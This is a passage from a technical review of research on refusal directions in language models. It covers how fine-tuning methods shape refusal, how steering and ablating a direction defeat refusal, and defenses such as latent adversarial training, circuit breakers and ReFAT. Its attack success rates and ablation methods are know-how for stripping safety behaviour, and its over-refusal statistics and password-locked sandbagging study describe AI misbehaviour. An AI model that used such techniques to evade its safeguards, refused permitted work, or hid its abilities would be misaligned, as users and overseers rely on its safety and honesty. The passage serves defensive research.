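The first term is ordinary imitation of the preferred reply. The second shrinks as the preferred reply becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. For example, if the preferred reply has probability 0.5 and the rejected one 0.2, their odds are 1 and 0.25, so R is 4. The imitation term is then 0.69 and the preference term only 0.02. ORPO at this setting therefore still involves a lot of imitation and should resemble supervised fine-tuning in some ways.

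ORPO needs a rejected reply for every prompt, so the researchers built a separate set of 11,179 prompts for it from BeaverTails. The other two methods used 20,000 prompts, most of them harmless. A difference between ORPO and the other methods could therefore come partly from the data.

### Effects on behavior

The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts that got a harmful answer, as classified by Llama Guard 3, and the percentage of harmless XSTest prompts that the model refused, as detected by string matching. The WildJailbreak set used here contains 2,000 adversarially worded requests, and the StrongREJECT set contains 420 prompts, some plain and some disguised by role play or encoding.

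| Model and training | WildJailbreak, harmful answers | StrongREJECT, harmful answers | XSTest, over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, base | 55.5 | 65.5 | 6.0 |
| Llama, supervised | 47.8 | 34.3 | 59.6 |
| Llama, reasoning | 45.3 | 6.7 | 42.8 |
| Llama, ORPO | 21.8 | 1.2 | 34.4 |
| Gemma, base | 59.1 | 72.1 | 0.4 |
| Gemma, supervised | 44.2 | 31.0 | 36.0 |
| Gemma, reasoning | 38.6 | 7.9 | 0.8 |
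| Gemma, ORPO | 3.4 | 0.0 | 31.6 |
| Qwen, base | 51.2 | 33.3 | 17.2 |
| Qwen, supervised | 35.3 | 7.4 | 62.4 |
| Qwen, reasoning | 36.6 | 4.3 | 24.0 |
| Qwen, ORPO | 18.8 | 3.8 | 32.0 |

ORPO gave the fewest harmful answers in all three models, although its lead over reasoning-based training on StrongREJECT in Qwen was within the margin of error. Supervised fine-tuning caused the most over-refusal in every model and usually the most harmful answers. Reasoning-based training nearly eliminated Gemma's over-refusal, but Gemma still answered more than a third of the WildJailbreak prompts.

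These large behavioral differences between models that share a starting point do not by themselves show how many directions underlie each model's refusals. A model can refuse more prompts simply because its activations on those prompts lie further along the same direction.

### Where the new directions point

For each trained model, the researchers used 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts to compute the difference in mean activations at every layer. They then compared the resulting directions layer by layer. All three training methods moved the direction away from the base model's, and each produced a different one. The supervised and ORPO directions were closer to each other than either was to the reasoning direction.

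How similar the directions are at each layer depends on the model. In Gemma, the three directions partly converge in layers 13 to 21 of 42. The supervised and ORPO directions then slowly diverge, with their cosine similarity falling from 0.8 to 0.72. In Qwen, only the supervised and ORPO directions converge in the middle layers. The directions converge least in Llama. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that Gemma's directions agree more because Google trained that model to imitate a larger one, but they didn't test this.

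A cosine of 0.72, or an angle of about 44 degrees, is far above the chance level. Sampling noise is unlikely to explain why it is below 1, because directions computed from resampled prompts had cosines above 0.9 in Gemma. The two methods therefore produced related but distinct directions. Removing the supervised direction from the ORPO model would leave about 69% of the length of that model's own difference in means (the square root of 1 − 0.72²), so a fair ablation test of the ORPO model needs a direction re-estimated from that model.

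The length of the difference in means, divided by the average activation length at the same layer, also varies with the training method. In Llama and Qwen, it peaks under supervised fine-tuning and ORPO (at layers 22 to 27 of 32 in Llama and 22 to 30 of 36 in Qwen) and then declines. Under reasoning-based training, it rises gradually through the network, with no sharp peak. In Gemma, however, the difference in means under ORPO is largest in the late layers.

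The paper describes the gradual rise as reasoning training distributing refusal instead of concentrating it, but this distribution is across layers. Each layer contributes one vector, and its length doesn't indicate whether the model has a second refusal direction.

The peak may be missing for a simpler reason. After reasoning training, Gemma starts its replies to both harmful and harmless prompts with the same marker, which opens a block of reasoning. By Labunets's argument about first tokens, training would then do little to separate harmful from harmless prompts at their end, because the next token is the same for both. The decision to refuse comes after the reasoning. This explanation fits Llama less well, because its reasoning-trained version often refuses direct harmful requests without writing any reasoning and still shows the gradual rise.

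### Which parts of the model matter

Activation patching measures how much one part of a model contributes to a behavior. The researchers run the model on a harmful prompt, replace the activation at one layer with the activation from a harmless prompt, and record the gap between the scores of the likeliest refusal token and the likeliest compliance token. The effect is:

effect = (gap after patching − gap on harmful prompt) / (gap on harmless prompt − gap on harmful prompt)

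If the gap is 6 on the harmful prompt and −4 on the harmless one, and patching a layer changes the harmful prompt's gap to 1, the effect is (1 − 6) / (−4 − 6) = 0.5. An effect of 1 means patching the layer alone makes the model respond as it does to a harmless prompt. For a single attention head or MLP, a positive effect means the component supports refusal, and a negative effect means it works against refusal.

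Late layers had the largest effects in all nine trained models. The components within those layers differed:

- In Llama, one attention head in layer 30 worked against refusal under all three methods, with an effect of −0.33 after supervised fine-tuning, −0.20 after reasoning and −0.15 after ORPO. After reasoning, the MLP in layer 31 dominated, with an effect of +0.90.
- In Gemma, supervised fine-tuning and ORPO gave all the tested components similar positive effects, between +0.24 and +0.47. Reasoning gave an uneven pattern, in which one late MLP worked against refusal (−0.44) and another supported it (+0.25).
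- In Qwen, MLPs mattered more than attention heads under every method.

Nguyen and colleagues call Gemma's even pattern redundant, and it may be, in the sense that the model could lose one component and still refuse. But the model could also depend entirely on one direction, because several components can write to the same direction in the residual stream. If ten blocks each add half a unit of r, disabling one block leaves nine contributions, while directional ablation removes all ten.

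The patching results also contain some noise. When the researchers ran the same Gemma checkpoint twice under matched settings, 18 of 256 harmless prompts changed from refusal to compliance. They warn that such changes can alter the estimated effects.

### Steering, and the test that is missing

The researchers added each model's refusal direction to its activations at several strengths. In the reasoning-trained Gemma model, steering toward refusal at layers 22 to 26 lowered the rate of harmful answers on 250 WildJailbreak prompts from 36.0% to 17.2%. In the reasoning-trained Qwen model, similar steering had almost no effect (32.4% to 30.8%). In Llama, steering degraded the model too much to be useful. At a coefficient of 10, accuracy on 200 MMLU questions fell to between 0% and 4% under every training method.

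The paper attributes Llama's collapse to an overlap between safety and general ability, and Gemma's stability to their separation. The coefficients may explain part of this difference. A coefficient sets the absolute size of the change to a model's activations, and a change of the same size disturbs a model more if its activations have smaller norms. Comparing models at equal coefficients can therefore make a difference in scale look like a difference in geometry.

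Steering away from refusal is the closest test to removing the refusal direction. In the ORPO version of Gemma, it lowered over-refusal from 31.6% to 20.4% but raised harmful answers only from 3.2% to 4.0%. In the supervised version of Qwen, it lowered over-refusal from 63.6% to 44.0% and raised harmful answers from 31.2% to 39.6%. This difference does not establish that ORPO gave Gemma a second refusal mechanism for truly harmful requests, because the steering may have been strong enough to stop refusals of harmless prompts near the refusal threshold but too weak to move harmful prompts across it.

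Nguyen and colleagues estimate only one refusal direction per layer and do not ablate any. They acknowledge that a difference in means only approximates refusal if refusal is a cone. Their experiment establishes that the training method changes where the refusal direction points, at which layers it is strong and which components write to it, but these changes are all compatible with refusal remaining a single direction. Testing whether reasoning or preference training adds another direction would require removing several re-estimated directions from each model and comparing what each model still refuses.

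### What a preference stage does to an existing direction

Developers usually fine-tune a model before applying preference optimization, so the model already has a refusal direction when the second stage begins. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tested whether that direction still works after preference optimization in four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, two built on Llama 3.1 and two from the OLMo 3 series. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which measures changes in the replies' probabilities against a frozen copy of the starting model.

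The researchers wanted to fix a fault in the training data. Some preference pairs rewarded complying with a harmful request, so ordinary DPO made the models less safe. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the average rate of harmful replies rose from 7.4% after supervised fine-tuning to 19.7% after DPO. The researchers tried dropping the pairs that most strongly favored compliance over refusal, adding a term to the loss that rewarded refusal, and shifting the model's activations along the refusal direction during training. With the added loss term, the same model's rate fell to 0.3%.

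The steering test used a refusal direction computed from each fine-tuned checkpoint before any preference training. This direction was then added, at a range of positive and negative strengths, to the models trained with each variant of DPO, and a classifier counted refusals on 200 held-out prompts. If the old direction still controls refusal, the refusal rate should rise with the strength. A flat refusal rate would mean that the direction no longer has any effect.

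Steering along a model's old refusal direction can stop working after training for two reasons. Suppose a model refuses when the first number in its activations is above 2, so its refusal direction is (1, 0). Training might rotate the direction, so that the model refuses when the second number is above 2 instead. Steering along (1, 0) then does nothing, but steering along (0, 1) works as well as before. Or training might leave no direction that steers refusal, and then neither works. Testing only the old direction can't distinguish these cases, so Bhalla and colleagues repeated the test with a direction re-estimated from each trained model.

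The old directions kept working after nearly every variant, including ordinary DPO, and in most cases gave curves similar to those of the re-estimated directions. This held even though the resulting models differed greatly in how often they refused. It agrees with Labunets's results on OLMo 2 checkpoints, where the direction stayed closely aligned from supervised fine-tuning onward.

The results also fit those of Nguyen and colleagues, who found that supervised fine-tuning and ORPO produce different directions. They applied each method separately to a base model, so each run had to build its own refusal direction, and the two could differ. A preference stage that starts from a fine-tuned model can reuse the existing direction. Even if that stage rotated the direction to a cosine of 0.72 with the original, the original would still have considerable influence.

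The exception was a variant meant to amplify refusal. In selected preference pairs, the researchers pushed the activations for the preferred reply away from refusal during training, so that the model would have to learn a stronger tendency to refuse to produce that reply. Afterward, steering toward compliance worked less well with both the old direction and the re-estimated one, and the drop was larger with the old one. Rotation alone would have weakened only the old direction, so training seems to have both rotated the direction and made the model less sensitive to it.

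Bhalla and colleagues treat this as a defect in which the model gets around the intervention. When they instead pushed the rejected replies toward refusal, the direction stayed usable and training worked better. For ablation, though, the exception is the most interesting result in the study. When the preferred reply is a refusal, the exceptional variant trains the model to refuse while its activations are pushed toward compliance, and a defender would want a model to resist such a push.

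Like other steering tests, this one doesn't measure how many directions refusal has, because a model with two refusal directions could produce the same steering curve as a model with one. Steering can also remove refusals that ablation doesn't. In Case C from the earlier toy examples, harmful prompts give (4, 0) or (0, 4), and the model refuses if either number is above 1.5. Ablating the difference in means leaves every refusal in place. But subtracting 1.25 × (2, 2) turns (4, 0) into (1.5, −2.5) and (0, 4) into (−2.5, 1.5), so the model complies with both.

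### Models that reason before they answer

A reasoning model's answer depends on both the request and the chain of thought it writes first. *Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) studied how this affects refusal in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that DeepSeek trained to imitate the reasoning of its larger R1 model.

The researchers computed one difference in means at the end of the user's request and another at the end of the reasoning. They then steered the model away from refusal on 100 harmful JailbreakBench requests, all of which it refused without steering. Each test combined steering with a different treatment of the reasoning text. In the table, "original" reasoning is what the model wrote without steering, and "steered" reasoning is what it wrote while being steered.

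| Direction used for steering | Reasoning text | Requests answered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Original | 0 |
| End of request | Original | 39 |
| End of reasoning | Original | 43 |
| End of request | None | 70 |
| End of request | Steered | 94 |
| None | Steered | 48 |

Steering reversed fewer than half of the refusals with the original reasoning in place, 70% with no reasoning, and 94% when the model could write new reasoning under steering. With steering turned off but the text written under steering left in place, the model still answered 48% of the requests.

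In a sample of 100, the main differences are too large to be due to chance, but the gap between 39% and 43% could be. The steering figures are the best results across all the layers the researchers tried, so they somewhat overstate how well steering works. The starting point of 0% also depends on the setup. *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2025) measured a 32% attack success rate for the same model on JailbreakBench, so decoding settings or the judge probably matter. The researchers did not test the model with the reasoning removed and no steering, so it is hard to say how much of the 70% is due to removing the reasoning alone.

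### A second carrier, or the same direction again?

Yang and colleagues conclude that refusal in such models is not mediated by a single direction, because the activations and the reasoning text encode it jointly. Swapping the text changes the answer, so the text clearly has a causal effect, but it doesn't follow that the text works through a different direction.

Suppose the model has only one refusal direction and refuses when the component along it is above some threshold. Each request contributes an amount of its own. The original reasoning, which gives ethical reasons to decline, adds 2, and the steered reasoning subtracts 2. Steering subtracts 3. The total change in each condition is then:

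- original reasoning, no steering: +2
- original reasoning, steering: −1
- steered reasoning, no steering: −2
- no reasoning, steering: −3
- steered reasoning, steering: −5

This is the same order as the measured rates of 0%, 39%, 48%, 70% and 94%. If requests differ in how strongly they trigger refusal, each further reduction brings more of them below the threshold. One direction could therefore produce the pattern, with the text as a further input to that direction.

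Steering shifts the activations at a single layer, but the reasoning text stays in the context. Later layers could attend to a sentence such as "this request is illegal" and add the refusal component back to the residual stream. A similar effect may explain why Llama-2 models with a safety-focused system prompt kept refusing after ablation.

To distinguish the two accounts, researchers could keep the original reasoning text fixed and remove the re-estimated direction at every layer and token position, including the reasoning tokens. If the refusals stopped, this would suggest that the text causes refusal through that direction. If they continued, the text would be causing refusal in some other way, which removing further directions could help identify. Steering at only one layer doesn't settle this because later layers can rebuild the component along that direction.

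Either way, the written reasoning is a backup only if it is left unaltered. In the 39% condition, the model kept refusing most requests because the researchers preserved reasoning it had written beforehand. Steering a model in ordinary use also changes the reasoning it writes, so the relevant figure is 94%. Writing out reasoning therefore doesn't by itself make refusal robust, and it probably doesn't fully explain why Qwen 3 8B resists the removal of its difference-in-means direction. However, the evidence comes from one model, and Yang and colleagues caution that they haven't tested which parts of the reasoning cause the model to refuse.

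### How the refusal signal changes during reasoning

Yin and colleagues used a linear probe to track refusal at each token of the reasoning. The probe is a classifier that multiplies an activation by a vector of learned weights and turns the result into a probability, which they call the refusal score. They trained it on 256 last-layer activations to distinguish prompts the model refuses from prompts it answers normally, and it was more than 95% accurate on held-out examples.

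In models that often comply with harmful requests, including the one that Yang's team used, the score rises as the model reads the request and stays high through most of the reasoning. It drops sharply at the last few tokens, which are fixed markers that close the reasoning. The researchers call this drop the refusal cliff. Safer reasoning models such as Phi-4-Reasoning show little or no drop, and their scores sometimes rise at the end.

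The high plateau may partly reflect recognition of harm rather than a coming refusal, because the refusals in the probe's training data came from harmful requests and the ordinary answers from harmless ones. If so, these models represent the request as harmful throughout but still don't refuse. The probe's high scores across so many positions are mild evidence that the reasoning text contributes to a shared refusal signal. However, the probe has only one weight vector, so it reads only one direction and couldn't detect a second signal.

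Cutting the reasoning short made these models refuse more often, whereas the original reasoning helped DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B withstand steering. Reasoning can evidently make a model more or less likely to refuse, and the findings probably differ because the studies used different requests. Yang's team used only requests that the model refused, where the reasoning supports refusal, while Yin's team also included requests that the model answered.

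A small number of attention heads, mostly in the deeper layers, cause the cliff by lowering the refusal score at the closing markers. When Yin and colleagues switched off 3% of the heads, attack success rates fell below 10%. They also fine-tuned the model on only 700 examples, chosen from a safety dataset of about 40,000 because they had the largest drops in refusal score. The model's attack success rate on JailbreakBench fell from 32.0% to 5.0%, compared with 2.5% after training on the full dataset. The success of such a small training set suggests that training mostly let an existing signal reach the answer, which wouldn't require a new refusal direction.

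## Latent adversarial training and circuit breakers

Bhalla and colleagues found that a model became harder to steer away from refusal when training pushed its activations toward compliance while still rewarding it for refusing. Latent adversarial training applies this idea more systematically by tailoring the push to each training example. Circuit breakers instead change how the model's activations develop as it processes harmful text. Either method could help a model stay safe after it loses a refusal direction, but for different reasons.

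### Adversarial training as a two-player game

The first player, the adversary, chooses a disturbance δ for each example that makes the loss as high as possible. The second player adjusts the model's weights θ to keep the loss low anyway:

minimize over θ: sum over examples of (the largest loss that any allowed δ can cause)

The disturbance δ can have length at most ε. Without this limit, the adversary could overwrite the input completely, leaving the model no information about it. The adversary usually takes several gradient steps that increase the loss, scaling δ back to length ε whenever it exceeds that length. For example, if ε is 5 and a step gives δ = (6, 8), which has length 10, the adversary scales it to (3, 4) before continuing.

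Adversarial training is difficult with text because tokens are discrete. The adversary can't change a word by a small amount, and searching for replacement words at every training step takes a lot of computation. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) instead change the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input. One loss trains the model to behave safely under these changes, and another keeps it useful on ordinary data. They report that this takes orders of magnitude less computation than searching for text, and that it also makes the model more robust to attacks made of real text.

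Latent adversarial training perturbs a model's hidden activations during training. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024), Casper, Schulze and colleagues perturbed the residual stream of Llama-2 7B at layer 4 of 32. They reasoned that hidden layers represent concepts more abstractly than the input does, so perturbing them might trigger failures that are hard to find through text. They also warned that the limit on the perturbation's size is hard to interpret or to choose in a principled way.

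Casper and colleagues use the disturbances to stand in for unfamiliar inputs, such as new jailbreaks. They state that their method is not meant to resist attackers who can edit activations, so it was not designed to defend against ablation.

Their adversary is untargeted, which means that it makes the desired reply less likely without aiming for any particular bad one. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, give the adversary a target. For a harmful request with one harmful reply and one refusal, it minimizes:

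attack loss = −ln P(harmful reply) − ln(1 − P(refusal))

The model is trained to minimize the same expression with the two replies swapped. If the disturbance gives the harmful reply a probability of 0.5 and the refusal 0.2, the attack loss is 0.69 + 0.22 = 0.91. The model's loss is 1.61 + 0.69 = 2.30, so training pushes it strongly to change. A further loss on undisturbed, harmless requests protects its general abilities. The adversary acts only on the prompt's tokens, at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, with a separate size limit at each layer.

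Sheshadri and colleagues combined this method with embedding-space training and tested it on Llama-3-8B. One attack, which writes the opening of a harmful reply for the model to continue, succeeded 48.8% of the time on the released chat model, 13.5% after additional refusal training, and 6.8% after refusal training with both kinds of disturbance. The MMLU score fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. All six attacks they tested work through text, so the results don't show how the model would respond to ablation.

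### Why disturbances might not spread refusal out

Abbas and colleagues expected latent adversarial training to spread refusal over more directions. If the adversary can disturb the one direction that carries refusal, a model that also stores the signal in other directions has a backup.

But a model can also become more robust by strengthening its existing signal, and the size limit may favor that solution. In Case B of the earlier toy examples, harmful prompts give (3, 3), and the model refuses if either number is above 1.5. To prevent refusal, the adversary must lower both numbers by 1.5, which takes a disturbance of length √(1.5² + 1.5²), or about 2.12. If the model instead had a single signal of the same total length, so that harmful prompts gave (4.24, 0), and the same threshold, the adversary would need a larger disturbance, lowering the first number by 2.74.

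With a limit of 2.5, the adversary defeats the model with two signals but not the model with one. Removing the first axis instead takes the one-signal model from (4.24, 0) to (0, 0), which ends refusal, but leaves the two-signal model at (0, 3), where it still refuses. Ablation removes the whole component along a direction, however large it is. Training against disturbances of limited size can therefore reward a stronger signal along one direction, which gives no protection against ablation.

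The toy model omits the many layers that real disturbances pass through before they affect the reply, and it may not include every solution that training could find. It shows only that there is no general reason to expect adversarial training to produce redundancy.

### What ablation does to the trained models

Abbas and colleagues compared the released Llama-2 7B chat model with two versions trained further, one with disturbances in the embeddings and the other with disturbances at layer 4. They used the training code published by Casper's team, so the latent training in the layer 4 version was untargeted. They estimated each model's refusal direction at the last token in layer 14 and removed it throughout the network. They also tried directions from other versions of the model. The table gives the percentage of 520 harmful requests that each model still refused.

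| Model | Own direction removed | Chat model's direction removed | Latent-trained model's direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released chat model | 20.4 | 20.4 | 10.8 |
| Embedding-space training | 38.1 | 24.0 | 13.7 |
| Latent training | 16.9 | 25.8 | 16.9 |

In the first column, embedding-space training looks clearly better than the alternatives. Its 95% confidence interval is 33.9% to 42.3%, well above the chat model's 16.9% to 23.9%. The latent-trained model has the lowest rate, although its interval overlaps with the chat model's. Abbas and colleagues conclude that latent training makes a model more vulnerable to removal of its own refusal direction.

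The embedding-trained model refuses 38.1% of requests with its own direction removed, but only 13.7% with the latent-trained model's direction removed. Its own difference in means is therefore a poor estimate of what its refusals depend on, and much of its apparent robustness comes from this error. The released chat model also refuses less with the latent-trained model's direction removed than with its own removed.

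A fairer comparison uses the most damaging direction tried on each model. By that standard, the refusal rates are 10.8% for the chat model, 13.7% after embedding-space training and 16.9% after latent training, which reverses the order of the two trained models. The gap between 10.8% and 16.9% is about three standard errors, so latent training may have helped slightly. But the researchers tried only two directions on the latent-trained model, compared with three on the embedding-trained model. With one direction removed, all three models comply with more than four-fifths of the requests.

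These intervals reflect the choice of test prompts, not the randomness of training. The comparison also lacks a model given the same additional fine-tuning without any disturbance. Casper and colleagues used random disturbances of equal size as a control, and a similar control here would help separate the effect of the adversary from that of further training.

### More concentrated, or two-dimensional?

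Abbas and colleagues also applied singular value decomposition to the differences between harmful and harmless activations. The first component accounted for 43.8% of the variance after embedding-space training, 49.4% in the released chat model and about 54% after latent training. The second accounted for about 5% in the first two models but 20% in the latent-trained one.

If these are shares of the squared singular values, they imply stable ranks of about 2.3 for embedding-space training, 2.0 for the chat model and 1.85 for latent training, although Abbas and colleagues don't make this calculation. Ranking the models by how often they refuse after their own refusal direction is ablated gives the same order, as Labunets's account would predict. But three models would match by chance one time in six, and the match disappears when the refusal rates come from ablating the most damaging directions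 instead. The stable rank here may track how well a difference in means captures the refusal direction, which is a narrower property than how well refusal survives ablation.

The paper describes the latent-trained model's refusal as both more concentrated and two-dimensional, and the same numbers give some support to both descriptions. The first two components explain about 74% of the variance in that model, compared with 54% in the chat model and 49% after embedding-space training. The latent-trained model needs two components to reach 70%, while the chat model needs at least six, because none of its components after the first explains more than 4.8%. By this measure, latent training reduced the spread, but it also made the second component about four times as large, which makes that component a plausible candidate for a second refusal direction.

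It is unknown whether the second component is related to refusal. It could reflect a difference in style or topic between the two sets of prompts that latent adversarial training happened to amplify. Stable rank can't resolve this, since it depends only on the largest component's share.

Removing both components together would be more informative. If the second component carries refusal, removing both should lower the latent-trained model's refusal rate well below the rate after removing only the first, whereas if it carries only style, the rate should change little further. The chat model would be a comparison, because its second component is small. Abbas and colleagues removed only one direction at a time, so they did not run a cumulative test like the one in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*.

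Some of the other evidence is mixed. When Abbas and colleagues plotted the activations at four layers, latent training seemed to bring harmful and harmless prompts closer together. They first took this as a sign that one direction could no longer capture refusal, but the decomposition then suggested the opposite. Ablation was still most effective at layer 14 in all three models, so there is little sign that training moved refusal to other layers. At layers 2 to 4, however, ablation made the latent-trained model produce unusually many invalid replies. Disturbances at layer 4 might explain the effect there, but not at layers 2 and 3.

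The experiment gives no good evidence that either kind of disturbance added a refusal direction. It covers only one model and the untargeted method. The targeted method might behave differently because it acts at four layers and trains on refusals directly. A more direct approach is to use removal of the refusal direction as the disturbance during training.

### How representation rerouting works

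Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* that refusal training teaches a model to decline but leaves it able to write the harmful answer, so an attack that gets past the refusal can obtain that answer. They wanted to interrupt the harmful answer itself. Their main method, representation rerouting, trains a copy of the model so that its activations on harmful text no longer resemble the original model's.

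The method uses two datasets. The circuit-breaker set contains harmful text, and the retain set contains text that the model should process as before, including ordinary conversations and XSTest prompts. The original model stays frozen for comparison. Training adds small adapters to the copy's weights and adjusts them to reduce two losses:

rerouting loss = max(0, cosine between the original and new activations on harmful text)

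retain loss = distance between the original and new activations on text to retain

Suppose the original activation on a harmful sentence is (3, 4). If the new activation is (4, 3), the cosine is 24/25, so the rerouting loss is 0.96. At (4, −3), the two vectors are orthogonal and the loss is 0. The loss is also 0 at (−3, −4), because the formula counts negative cosines as 0. The loss therefore pushes the activation away from its original direction without specifying a new one.

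The weights of the two losses change during training. At step t of T, the rerouting loss has weight α(1 − t/2T), and the retain loss has weight αt/2T. With α = 10, as in the Llama-3 experiment, the weights move from about 10 and 0 at the start to 5 and 5 at the end. The model first learns to disrupt harmful text, then increasingly to preserve its behavior on other text. Zou and colleagues compute the rerouting loss at layers 10 and 20.

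In a model that already refuses well, a harmful request may trigger the refusal mechanism instead of the process that writes harmful text. For Llama-3-8B, the researchers therefore removed the request from some harmful examples and kept only the harmful reply. This lowered the average success rate across six attacks from 5.8% to 2.5%. They also added refusals to the retain set to preserve the model's existing refusal behavior.

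### What happens on harmful text

Zou and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B the opening of a harmful reply and compared its activations with and without rerouting. From layer 10 onward, the cosine similarity between the two sets of activations began to change sharply while the model was still reading this opening. Layer 5 changed little, as expected, since the loss acts only on later layers. The norms of the activations also often grew greatly, although the rerouting loss doesn't directly control them.

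The change sometimes comes later. When the researchers disguised a key word in the opening they gave to a Mistral model, the activations shifted only after the model had begun writing. The cosines fell slightly and the norms in later layers rose steeply. Zou and colleagues say this is common under attack, with the model starting a harmful answer and then switching to meaningless text before it reveals anything dangerous.

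The table shows how often Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers to HarmBench requests before and after rerouting, in percent.

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4 | 1.2 |
| Writing the opening of the reply | 84.9 | 3.3 |
| Optimizing the input embeddings | 80.4 | 9.6 |
| Steering the activations | 91.2 | 8.7 |

General abilities barely changed, with the score on MT-Bench, a test of instruction following, falling from 8.05 to 8.00 out of 10. Refusals of ordinary requests rose from 2.2% to 6.2%. The steering attack is the closest to ablation, because it shifts activations along directions computed from harmful and harmless prompts to make the model produce harmful text. But it shifts them by a fixed amount instead of removing their component along the direction, so it can't replace an ablation test.

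### A second safeguard instead of a wider refusal

The model may now have two safeguards in sequence, which would explain these results more simply than refusal having more dimensions. The first is ordinary refusal, which the model mostly decides on at the end of the prompt. The second disrupts harmful text as the model writes it. If ablation makes the model attempt a harmful answer to 80% of requests, but it finishes only 5% of those because of rerouting, the attack success rate is 0.8 × 0.05, or 4%. Refusal itself could still depend entirely on the direction that ablation removed.

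Several details favor this explanation. The training data deliberately includes harmful replies without requests, which trains the model to break down when refusal has already failed. The retain set trains it to keep refusing as before. A triggered circuit breaker also usually produces incoherent text, whereas a second refusal direction should produce refusals.

Zou and colleagues also tested a monitor that leaves the model's weights unchanged. It reads the activations for each token of a reply and replaces the reply with a refusal message if it detects harm. With a simple linear classifier as the monitor, the average attack success rate over five settings fell from 32.6% to 9.0% in Llama-3-8B, compared with 3.1% for rerouting. The attackers did not know about the monitor, and their attacks would probably have succeeded more often if they had. The monitor provides much of the same protection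 as rerouting even though it can't change how many directions the model uses to refuse, so a large drop in attack success is weak evidence about the dimension of refusal.

*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) supports the view that rerouting is an added mechanism. It studies models that perform well only if the prompt contains a password. One fixed intervention recovered 99% of the hidden ability in an ordinary locked model but none of it after rerouting. With the password, the rerouted models still scored within 0.04 of the original accuracy, so rerouting had blocked access to the ability without erasing it. The paper also reports that removing the rerouting adapter restores the ordinary lock, but this is weaker evidence because removing an adapter always restores the earlier weights. The study concerns question answering, and refusals might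 respond differently.

The two safeguards may not be fully separate. Zou and colleagues apply the rerouting loss to both the user's and the assistant's text, so training could also alter the activations at the end of the prompt, where researchers estimate the refusal direction. They also mention that a future version could send harmful activations toward a refusal direction. This would replace gibberish with clearer replies, but both safeguards could then depend on the same direction, and removing it might disable both.

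### When several directions are removed

Brugere and colleagues report that removing several directions at once defeats a rerouted model's protection, while removing one does not. If this holds generally, the protection depends on more than one direction, but few enough to remove together. This resembles Case C, where removing the difference in means doesn't stop the model from refusing but removing both axes does.

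The extra directions need not represent refusal. A circuit breaker has to respond to some feature of harmful text, and removing several directions may erase that feature along with the refusal direction. The circuit breaker would then fail because the model could no longer distinguish harmful text from other text. Refusal could therefore still be a single direction even if the model's protection as a whole depends on several.

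The model's replies after a single direction is removed could help distinguish these possibilities. If it still writes clear refusals, it has another way to produce them. If it begins to comply and then breaks down, the circuit breaker is preventing the harmful response. Attack success rates don't distinguish these outcomes because both count as equally safe. It is also unclear how many rerouted models withstand the removal of a single direction, since Brugere and colleagues found that rerouting gave Qwen2.5-7B almost no protection against this attack.

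## Training refusal to survive removal of its direction

Latent adversarial training and circuit breakers may protect a model against ablation, but neither trains for this directly. Later methods do, by removing a refusal direction from the model's activations while it learns to refuse harmful requests. The model can then lower its training loss only by refusing some other way. ReFAT keeps recomputing the direction it removes, DeepRefusal removes one fixed direction at random places, and fail-closed alignment removes a growing set of directions.

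### ReFAT

Yu and colleagues based refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT) on their finding that successful jailbreaks suppress the refusal direction. If very different attacks do this, training can imitate them all by subtracting that direction from the model's activations, without searching for a new attack at every step.

They also tested whether the refusal direction is close to the worst disturbance an adversary could choose. They ranked it against 99 random vectors of the same length by how far each shifted the model from refusal toward compliance, and directions from the last few layers were close to the worst case. This is weak evidence because random vectors with thousands of entries are nearly orthogonal to any direction that matters. Their experiment on restoring the refusal component in jailbreak prompts is better evidence.

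Every four training steps, ReFAT computes a new difference in means at each layer from 32 harmful and 32 harmless training prompts. On about half of the steps, it removes these directions from the activations on harmful prompts, in roughly the last three-quarters of the layers, and trains the model to refuse anyway. The loss is:

loss = ½ × (refusal loss with the directions removed) + ½ × (refusal loss with them intact) + (loss on helpful answers to harmless requests)

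Recomputing the direction as the model changes is meant to prevent training from succeeding just by rotating refusal away from an outdated estimate.

The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that got a harmful answer under ablation, averaged over three judge models.

| Further training | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3 | 85.6 | 92.8 |
| Refusal training | 50.8 | 70.0 | 44.2 |
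| Embedding-space adversarial training | 36.5 | 67.2 | 64.4 |
| Latent adversarial training | 45.0 | not tested | not tested |
| ReFAT | 10.4 | 21.1 | 18.8 |

The refusal training in the second row used the same refusal data without removing any direction. The experiment on extended refusals had no such control, which here shows that most of the improvement comes from the removal. ReFAT lowered the Llama model's MMLU score by only 0.7 points and did not increase its over-refusal. Each ReFAT weight update took an average of 1.5 forward passes and one backward pass, compared with 11 of each for embedding-space and latent training.

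With the directions ablated, the trained Llama model often opened in a breezy, compliant tone and then declined a sentence later. The directions seem to have still partly controlled how the reply opened, but no longer whether the model refused. As with extended refusals, the decision may have moved to a later token.

ReFAT might look less effective under a stronger attack. Yu and colleagues reset the component along each direction to its average on harmless prompts, which made the original Llama-3-8B answer only 53.3% of harmful requests. Two later studies removed the component outright, and the same model answered about 92%. Yu and colleagues don't say explicitly whether they re-estimated the directions from each trained model before testing it. Brugere and colleagues, who later trained eight models with ReFAT, object that an attacker can always compute a new direction from other prompts,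 layers or token positions.

Some jailbreaks still worked on the ReFAT model without ablation. Several got it to answer in Italian or heavy slang. Yu and colleagues computed their directions from ordinary English instructions, so they suggest using more varied prompts.

### DeepRefusal

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, introduced DeepRefusal, which computes one refusal direction from the original model and uses it throughout training. At each training step, the method makes a random choice for every layer and another for every token position within it. With Q and M each equal to 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, the activation becomes:

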